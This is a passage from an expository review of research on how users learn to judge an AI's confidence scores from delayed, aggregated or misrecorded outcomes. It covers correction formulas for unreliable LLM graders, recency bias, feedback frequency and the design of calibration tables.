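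Evidence from patients partly supports this. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, learned poorly from immediate feedback but normally when it came a few seconds later. In healthy people, learning from delayed feedback activated the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, and they later remembered those events better. By contrast, people with amnesia had trouble only with delayed feedback, according to *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback*. However, *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* notes that the two systems share some mechanisms.

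What happens during a feedback delay seems to matter as much as how long it lasts. In *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) reproduced the harm that delay does to information-integration learning when they filled the delay with an image similar to the ones people were sorting. The harm disappeared when they used a fixed, less similar pattern, and it shrank when the feedback gave the correct category after a mistake instead of just "wrong". An AI's user usually spends the wait on more cases with more confidence scores, which is closer to seeing the similar image than the fixed pattern.

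Delay can hurt rule-based learning too, if people have to keep too much in mind. In *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) had 105 people sort striped patterns by how fine the stripes were. Some had to learn two cut-offs and others three. Delaying feedback by five seconds reduced accuracy only for those learning three. Ell and colleagues think that the remembered position of a cut-off drifts over time, and that people can hold only a few steady at once. Confidence is also a single scale, so a user who needs only one cut-off, such as following the AI above 80%, may cope with delay better than one trying to learn what 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% each mean.

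Some experiments delayed feedback until the end of a block, which brings them closer to aggregate feedback. Smith, Boomer and colleagues, in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, found that this eliminated information-integration learning but left rule-based learning intact. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, ran five further experiments of this kind. After every six pictures, participants in the deferred groups heard a high tone for each right answer, followed by a low tone for each wrong one. They therefore knew how many answers they had got right, but not which ones. The table gives accuracy in the last 100 of 600 trials, for four of the comparisons:

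| What people had to learn | Pictures | Feedback after each answer | Feedback after every six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about one feature | Dots | 85% | 84% |
| A rule about two features | Lines | 82% | 74% |
| A rule about two features | Dots | 75% | 72% |
| Two features combined, no simple rule | Dots | 82% | 70% |

The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance. The table probably understates the harm in the other two rows, because it leaves out people who were still scoring below 60% at the end. In the experiment with lines, this excluded 17 people with deferred feedback and three with immediate feedback. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that the effect of picture type is hard to explain with either the theory of two learning systems or the simpler idea that delay hurts harder tasks more.

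People can apparently learn a one-feature rule when told only how many answers they got right, perhaps by trying the rule on six pictures and checking their score. They may learn it more slowly, since they were less accurate in the first 100 trials than the group given immediate feedback, though Edmunds and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. If this applies to judging an AI's confidence, late outcomes should do little lasting harm when people are learning a simple confidence cut-off, but could do more harm when they are learning to sense which of the AI's "90%" answers are doubtful.

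None of these experiments used confidence scores, and a five-day wait is over 40,000 times longer than ten seconds. To learn from an outcome that arrives days later, people have to rely on records or their memory of the case.

### When one result follows many decisions

A late result often depends on several decisions, which makes it harder to tell which one was wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval strategy game. Twenty-six people played six games each. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many for attack. Players saw the final score at the end of the game.

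Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of attacks. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser recommended sending several immediately. After a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often switched to attacking late but left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to switch after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong adviser.

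The evidence for this is limited. The sample was small, and no group got immediate feedback, so the experiment can't show that delay caused the mistake. The delay was also incomplete, because players could see a running score. Parakh and Feigh asked players how much they trusted each adviser but didn't analyse the answers, so they infer blame from changes in play. Difficulty could explain some of those changes, since hard games tended to produce bad scores and any game that followed a hard one was easier.

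Even an ideal learner can't always tell from final results whose error caused a failure. Suppose a task succeeds only if two advisers are both right, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. If their errors are independent, 63% of tasks succeed, whichever adviser is weaker. The user therefore can't tell which adviser to doubt from either a long series of final results or a summary of them. To find out, the user has to learn whether each adviser was right, or sometimes override one and compare the results.

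Combined results also contain less information about a single AI. A project might succeed only if five answers, each given by the AI with 90% confidence, are all correct. If such answers are correct 70% of the time, about 17% of projects succeed, compared with 59% if they are correct 90% of the time. By the method used earlier, an ideal learner would need about eight project results, or 40 answers, to tell these two accuracy rates apart. That is twice as many answers as when the learner sees each outcome separately.

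### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Unlike chance variation, recording errors don't average out as cases accumulate. A clerk may tick the wrong box, a laboratory test may give a false result, or an AI that grades another AI's answers may misjudge them.

Let p be the share of answers that are right and e the share of outcomes that someone records wrongly, and suppose that such mistakes are equally common for right and wrong answers. An answer appears to be right if it was right and the record is correct, or if it was wrong and the record is incorrect:

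apparent share right = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

These errors pull the figures for 70% and 90% closer together, so it takes more cases to tell them apart:

| Outcomes recorded wrongly | 70% appears as | 90% appears as | Cases needed at the 90% level | Cases needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 66% | 82% | 41 | 205 |
| 20% | 62% | 74% | 87 | 435 |

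The last column again assumes that one case in five has the 90% score. The learner also has to know how often outcomes are recorded wrongly. If half of them were, every AI would appear to be right 50% of the time, and the learner could not tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one with any number of cases.

A single reported error should also count for less when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. If an AI is right 90% of the time and 10% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, 18% of its answers will be reported as wrong, but half of those will be right. One reported error then multiplies the odds that the AI is right 70% of the time rather than 90% by only 0.34/0.18, or about 1.9, instead of the 3 that would apply if every record were accurate. A user who treats every reported error as real will therefore lose too much confidence in the AI.

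Someone who sees single outcomes may notice when one is obviously misrecorded and ignore it. A summary hides individual errors and can make the result look more certain than it is. If the running example's AI gave 10,000 answers at 90% confidence and 10% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, a calibration table would show that it was right 66% of the time, with a standard error of only half a point, when the true figure is 70%. With the same rate of recording errors, a perfectly calibrated AI would appear to be right 82% of the time at 90% confidence, so it would look overconfident. A user who is right 85% of the time alone might then stop following its answers, even though they are right 90% of the time.

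If e is known, rearranging the formula gives the correction:

p = (apparent share right − e)/(1 − 2e)

In the running example, the corrected figure is (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70. The correction removes the bias but increases chance variation. With 100 cases, the standard error is 4.6 points if the records are perfect, 5.9 after correcting for 10% error, and 8.1 after correcting for 20%. A wrong value of e also leaves some bias. If the error rate is really 20% but the user assumes 10%, the corrected figure is 65% instead of 70%.

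### Correcting for an unreliable grader

Recording errors are often lopsided. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general formula for language models that grade answers. Let q₁ be the chance that the grader marks a right answer as right, and q₀ the chance that it marks a wrong answer as wrong. Then

apparent share right = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

p = (apparent share right + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

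The second line is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. When q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e, it becomes the simpler correction above. In practice, nobody knows the grader's error rates exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a smaller set of answers whose correctness is known and adjusting the confidence interval for the uncertainty in those estimates.

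*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small, as it is with a poor grader. If the grader is right only 55% of the time on both kinds of answer, the denominator is 0.1, so a chance difference of one percentage point in the apparent figure changes the corrected figure by ten. Error rates measured on one AI's answers may also be wrong for another's, and presumably for the same AI after an update.

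The paper also considers a method that uses human checks more directly. In its simplest form, the method takes the share of a sample that people judged correct, then adds the grader's figure for all the cases minus its figure for the sample. If people judge 69% of the sample correct, and the grader's figures are 66% for all the cases and 64% for the sample, the estimate is 69 + (66 − 64) = 71%.

A grader that misses most errors can make an overconfident AI look underconfident. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI grader that monitored customer transactions handled by other AI systems and detected only about 20% of the kinds of failure present. Suppose a grader detects 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. The running example's AI, which is wrong 30% of the time at 90% confidence, would appear to be wrong only 6% of the time. Users would see 94% accuracy at 90% confidence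 and conclude that the AI was underconfident.

If the detection rate is 20%, dividing 6% by 0.2 recovers the true error rate of 30%. But the grader in *Catching One in Five* reported no failures in one batch, and dividing zero by 0.2 still gives zero. The paper concludes that such a result can't put any limit on the true failure rate without independent human checks. Its 20% figure is a share of the kinds of failure, not of individual failures, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the correction.

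### Do people overreact to recent outcomes?

Even correctly recorded outcomes can mislead people. Goodwin and colleagues report that forecasters often overreact to the latest value because they mistake random variation for a new pattern, and that outcome feedback makes this worse. In their experiment, 59 students forecast the prices of 30 stocks over three weeks. When students forecast a price range, outcome feedback worked nearly as well as calibration summaries if they knew the companies' names. When they forecast whether a price would rise or fall, outcome feedback didn't help even if they knew the names. Goodwin and colleagues had expected names to help by making people pay more attention to the whole price history.

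Runs of errors are common even when an AI's accuracy hasn't changed. An AI with a constant accuracy of 70% has about a 62% chance of getting at least three answers in a row wrong somewhere in 50 cases. Someone who starts with an accurate estimate of 70% and updates it with a learning rate of 0.2 would lower it to 36% after three errors in a row, and might start rejecting answers that are usually right.

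People don't always give recent outcomes extra weight, however. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed answers from 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but one group believed they showed an AI's predictions of share prices, another a human's predictions, and a third rolls of dice.

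The experiment tested for both the hot-hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of successes to continue or to reverse, respectively, even though the outcomes are independent. To separate the effect of order from the number of successes, Herold and colleagues compared each sequence with the same outcomes in reverse order.

For the AI, the number of successes mattered far more than their order. People counted on the AI's next prediction slightly more than 20% of the time when most of the previous eight had failed, and about 80% of the time when most had succeeded. The results for human predictions were similar, while for dice the share rose from about 40% to 65%. People were slightly less likely to count on the AI when the successes came late in the sequence, so they showed no sign of the hot-hand fallacy. They expected a reversal much more strongly with dice.

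A learner who started at 50% with a fixed learning rate of 0.2 would have reacted differently, reaching 78% after success, failure, success, failure and four successes, but only 65% after the same outcomes in reverse. Herold's participants may have given recent outcomes less weight because they saw all eight together. They didn't have to remember earlier results, so the finding applies more to lists of outcomes than to feedback after each case. They also saw no confidence scores.

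Participants may still have read too much into chance. Next-day share prices are very hard to predict, so eight predictions reveal little about a forecaster's skill. Herold and colleagues didn't assess whether participants' expectations were justified, but a later part of the experiment shows that luck affected participants' choices. After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many outcomes they had predicted correctly and chose an AI or a human as the source of one more sequence. For most sequences, the researchers had found real cases with each possible ninth outcome. They could make the most popular answers mostly right or mostly wrong by randomly assigning people to one of two sets of outcomes.

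Among people who had seen AI predictions, the average score was about 16 out of 24 with the favourable outcomes and 8 with the unfavourable ones. After the favourable outcomes, 65% chose the AI again, compared with 47% after the unfavourable ones. Among people who had seen human predictions, 25% and 12% chose a human again. The planned test compared the size of the effect in these two groups and found no clear difference. The overall effect of good and bad scores was statistically clear, but Herold and colleagues hadn't planned to test it. The score was a total over 24 cases, so the result suggests that people can overreact to summaries as well as to single outcomes.

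### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, which give people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015) relates two of Hogarth's examples in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon sees whether her forecast was right, while an emergency-room physician works in a wicked one and may never find out what happened to patients after they left.

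*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment kind when the setting where people learn closely matches the setting where they use what they have learned, and wicked when it doesn't. Even prompt and accurate feedback can therefore be misleading. In the earlier example with two types of question, the AI's "90%" answers were right 96% of the time on routine questions and 44% on unusual ones. A user who practises only on routine questions will learn to trust "90%" and then be wrong more than half the time when following it on unusual ones. A calibration table covering thousands of routine questions would only make the user more certain that "90%" can be trusted.

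Users' decisions can also make feedback misleading. Suppose an AI predicts machine failures with 90% confidence and would be right 70% of the time if nobody intervened. If engineers repair the machine after half of these warnings, and the repairs always work, only 35% of the warnings will be followed by a failure. Someone who counts the rest as false alarms will think the AI is usually wrong, and the AI will seem less accurate the more often engineers act on its warnings.

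## How often should feedback come, and should the two kinds be combined?

It is probably best to show users the outcome of each case together with a calibration table that updates often but covers many cases. Nobody appears to have tested this with an AI. Some studies of other tasks found that people did better when feedback came less often, but only some of the likely reasons for this apply to confidence scores.

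### Practising a timed movement

In an experiment by Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989), four groups practised a movement and saw their results after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 72 students had to move a slide along a track, changing direction twice, in exactly one second. Each summary was a graph showing the time of every attempt in the set, so all four groups eventually saw the same kind of information.

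Frequent feedback helped during practice. Average times were off target by 22 milliseconds for students who saw every result immediately, and by 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds for those who saw summaries of 5, 10 and 15 attempts. In a test without feedback ten minutes later, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days, the order had reversed. The group that had seen every result immediately was off by 51 milliseconds and the group with the longest summaries by 26, with the others in between. This difference was only just statistically significant.

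Schmidt and colleagues favour the guidance hypothesis, that constant correction keeps people on target during practice, but they come to depend on it and don't learn to notice their own errors. This fits the results two days later, when students who had received frequent feedback were about as consistent from one attempt to the next as the others, but their times drifted away from the one-second target, as if they couldn't tell they were off.

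Later evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Another experiment in Schmidt and Shapiro's report compared feedback after every attempt with feedback after every third and found no significant difference in later tests. In *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (McKay, 2020), 72 people putted golf balls from behind a screen, with feedback on all 50 putts or on a gradually shrinking share that averaged half. Feedback frequency made no significant difference the next day. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers covering 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback at any point, although the individual studies were far too small.

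A preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated that less frequent feedback improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 in later tests. The difference between those two estimates could easily be due to chance. In some experiments, more frequent feedback worked better. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning to coordinate their arm joints remained more accurate after feedback on every attempt than after feedback on half of them.

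These results count against the guidance hypothesis, which predicts a benefit both from leaving out half the feedback and from delivering all of it in batches. They don't directly contradict the 1989 experiment, which tested batches.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it depends largely on motor skill. The students had to reproduce a movement from memory, and nothing on the track showed them whether it had taken a second. An AI's user still sees the confidence score after feedback stops, and can write down that "90%" means about 70%. Dependence is a more plausible risk for users who also have to judge the answers themselves, since they may try less hard if they always learn the truth within seconds.

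### Ordering stock

A second group of experiments uses a game in which players order perishable goods before knowing how many customers will want them. *Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four such experiments, in which more frequent feedback reduced performance when demand was random. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students in the first experiment played two 30-day games, placing orders and receiving reports every day, every three days or every six. All of them saw each day's sales. Those who ordered daily earned the least, especially when demand varied widely. Lurie and Swaminathan conclude that frequent reports made people focus too much on recent data and compare too little across periods.

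In *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (2008), Bolton and Katok made some people keep the same order for several rounds. In one version, described in the online appendix, each player made 100 decisions, paying 3 francs for each item and selling it for 12, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Some players could change their order only every ten rounds, choosing from 35, 50 or 75 items, and saw results averaged over those rounds. *Impulse Balance and Multiple-Period Feedback in the Newsvendor Game* reports, in line with earlier findings, that such standing orders move average orders towards the best quantity, and predicts this effect from a model of how people respond to past results.

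Ten-round averages could make the better order easier to identify. After the fixed cost of 200 francs per round, ordering 75 items earns 142 francs on average and ordering 50 earns 103. But ordering 75 earns more only when demand is at least 57, which happens in 44% of rounds. Someone who compared the two after a single round would therefore usually prefer 50, even though it earns less on average. Over ten rounds, ordering 75 earns more about 82% of the time.

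*Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* explains that giving recent results too much weight also leads people to order too little when the best order is high, because the most recent demand will usually be below that order. In this version of the game, demand is below 75 in 74% of rounds.

These findings apply only partly to AI confidence. In the first Lurie and Swaminathan experiment and under Bolton and Katok's standing orders, people both received reports less often and made fewer decisions, so either change could have produced the benefit. An AI's user has to decide each case as it comes, but could still keep the same rule for a while, such as following the AI when its confidence is at least 90% and checking everything below that.

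Bolton and Katok's players also knew the exact odds of each level of demand. They could learn nothing about future sales from past sales, so reacting to the latest figure could only hurt. An AI's user doesn't know how often the AI's "90%" answers are right and has to learn this from outcomes. Ignoring the first 20 outcomes would keep the user from overreacting to chance, but the user also wouldn't learn from them that the AI is overconfident.

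### Weekly and monthly reports at work

A field experiment comes closer to the AI user's situation, because people went on doing the same job whatever reports they received. Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016), in *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail*, randomly assigned 800 home-repair professionals in Spain to four kinds of feedback on customer satisfaction. The reports came weekly or monthly, and gave either the number of customers who gave a score of 6 or less out of 10 or a list of the jobs that received those scores. Everyone also received a monthly total, which determined a bonus.

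Over three months, customers were unhappy with 8.4% of jobs in the group with monthly lists, about two percentage points less than in the group with only monthly totals. Both weekly groups did about as well as the group with only monthly totals. Adding detail therefore seemed to help only when reports were infrequent.

Casas-Arce and colleagues think the professionals relied too much on their latest report, which covered only one week for the weekly groups. Losing hope of the monthly bonus could also explain why people with weekly reports did badly after an early complaint. But if their last report had been bad, the weekly groups also fell behind in the first week of a new month, when the bonus had started afresh.

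The advantage of the monthly lists is less certain than it looks. The two monthly groups received their first reports under the new system on 3 June, so the lists can't explain any difference between the groups in May, the first of the three months. In an analysis of week-by-week results, the lists' advantage over monthly totals was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The explanation should also apply to reading an AI's confidence, because a user can give too much weight to today's errors as easily as a plumber can to last week's complaints. It's less clear how to prevent this. Casas-Arce and colleagues note that frequent reports did harm in the stock-ordering experiments even though the reports included all past results. But Herold's participants, who saw eight of an AI's outcomes at once, gave no extra weight to the most recent ones. Showing past results on the screen may help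 only if people can take them in at a glance.

Very frequent reports may also tire people. *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) found that performance rose and then fell as feedback became more frequent, and that people made less effort at the highest frequencies.

### How many cases should a summary cover?

Suppose the AI in the running example answers 20 questions a day, one in five of them at 90% confidence. The 90% row has 4 cases in a daily table, 20 in a weekly table (5 working days) and 80 in a monthly table (20 working days). The AI is right on 70% of these answers, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is 23 percentage points for a day, 10 for a week and 5 for a month, with each halving taking four times as long.

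A table should show this uncertainty next to the result. The simplest method, adding and subtracting about two standard errors, fails with few cases. If all four of a day's answers were right, the estimated standard error would be zero, which would imply that the AI is certainly right every time. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For k right answers out of n, its 95% range is

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

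For four right out of four, this gives 51% to 100%. Typical rows for the three periods would look like this:

| Period | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 30–95% |
| Week | 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Month | 90% | 80 | 56 | 70% | 59–79% |

The day's range includes both 70% and 90%, so the row should show "too few cases to tell" instead of leaving the user to compare 75% with 90%. The week's range excludes 90%, but one week won't always be enough. In nearly a quarter of weeks, the AI would get at least 16 right and the range would include 90%.

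Ranges can mislead too. Even if an AI is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 23% chance that at least one 95% range in a five-row table will miss the stated confidence. Checking the table every day creates more chances for a false alarm. The ranges cover only chance variation. They will be too narrow if many of the cases are near-copies of each other, and in the wrong place if someone recorded the outcomes wrongly.

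Longer intervals between tables make each row more reliable but leave the user uncorrected for longer. To compare these two effects, suppose a user who is right 80% of the time alone starts by following all the AI's "90%" answers. The AI is right on only 70% of them, so following each one adds 0.1 mistakes on average. Once tables start to arrive, the user looks only at the latest one and follows the "90%" answers only if it shows that they were right more than 80% of the time.

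| Table covers | Chance that a table misleads the user | Extra mistakes in 60 working days | Extra mistakes in 240 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last day | 24% | 6.1 | 23.3 |
| The last week | 11% | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| The last month | 2% | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| All cases so far, updated daily | 24% on day 1, 2% after a month | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If users have to choose between separate daily, weekly and monthly tables, the best interval depends on how long the AI stays the same. Users make the fewest mistakes with weekly tables if an update changes the AI every three months, and with monthly tables if it stays the same for a year. A user who gets monthly tables makes eight of their mistakes before the first table arrives.

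The running table does much better than any of them because it can correct the user on the second day while keeping earlier cases. Daily updates are a problem only if each table covers a single day.

A running table goes out of date when the AI changes, because the old cases outnumber the new ones. Starting a new table after every known update would fix this. For unannounced changes, a table of only the last 80 cases would fully reflect the AI's new accuracy within a month, but its standard error would never fall below about 5 points.

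The calculation assumes that users follow the latest table mechanically. Real users may remember earlier tables, which would make separate daily tables less harmful. They may also ignore the range and react to every small change in a running table.

### Combining outcomes with summaries

Several of the experiments on how people use summaries combined the two kinds of feedback. In the share-price experiment, forecasters who received both summaries and outcomes had better overall scores than those who received outcomes alone. Behzad's participants learned the result of every decision, and they made better decisions when they were also shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases. An overall accuracy figure had very little effect. Stanciu and Fiser gave people single outcomes and regular totals, but the totals weren't broken down by confidence level, and most people still failed to correct for an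 adviser's overconfidence. These results suggest that adding a summary can help if it is detailed enough to change decisions about particular cases.

An early study of movement found that adding a summary didn't undo the drawbacks of immediate feedback. As Schmidt and Shapiro describe it, Lavery (1962) gave people immediate results, summaries or both. During practice, the group given both did about as well as the group given only immediate results, and it lost about as much accuracy once feedback stopped. The group given only summaries started worse but kept its accuracy. If immediate feedback does harm by making people depend on it, adding a summary doesn't remove the cause. This matters less for an AI's user, who has little reason to become dependent in this way.

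For AI confidence, showing single outcomes alongside a running calibration table is a reasonable proposal, but there is no direct evidence for it. The table would tally outcomes at each confidence level, and the single outcomes would still let the user notice which kinds of question the AI gets wrong.

The main risk is that a vivid error will distract the user from the table. A display could reduce this risk by showing each outcome as a change in the relevant row. If the AI made another mistake at 90% confidence, the user would see "wrong" next to a row changing from 56 right out of 79 (71%) to 56 out of 80 (70%). A user with a learning rate of 0.2 and no table would lower their estimate from 71% to 57% after the same mistake.

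Another option is a monthly table with examples of confident errors. The closest evidence for this comes from the repair experiment, in which the most successful group received a monthly total and a list of the jobs that had gone badly. But those professionals could use the list to change how they worked, whereas an AI's user can only learn when to doubt its answers.

Examples of errors can also mislead if they come without examples of successes. Suppose the AI gave 80 confident answers in a month and got 24 wrong, including 18 about tax law. If only 20 of the 80 answers were about tax law, it got 90% of those wrong, which is a good reason to distrust it on that subject. If 60 were about tax law, it got 30% of those wrong, the same rate as on other subjects. The list of errors should therefore give the number of right answers of the same kind, or include a random sample of confident answers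 that were right.
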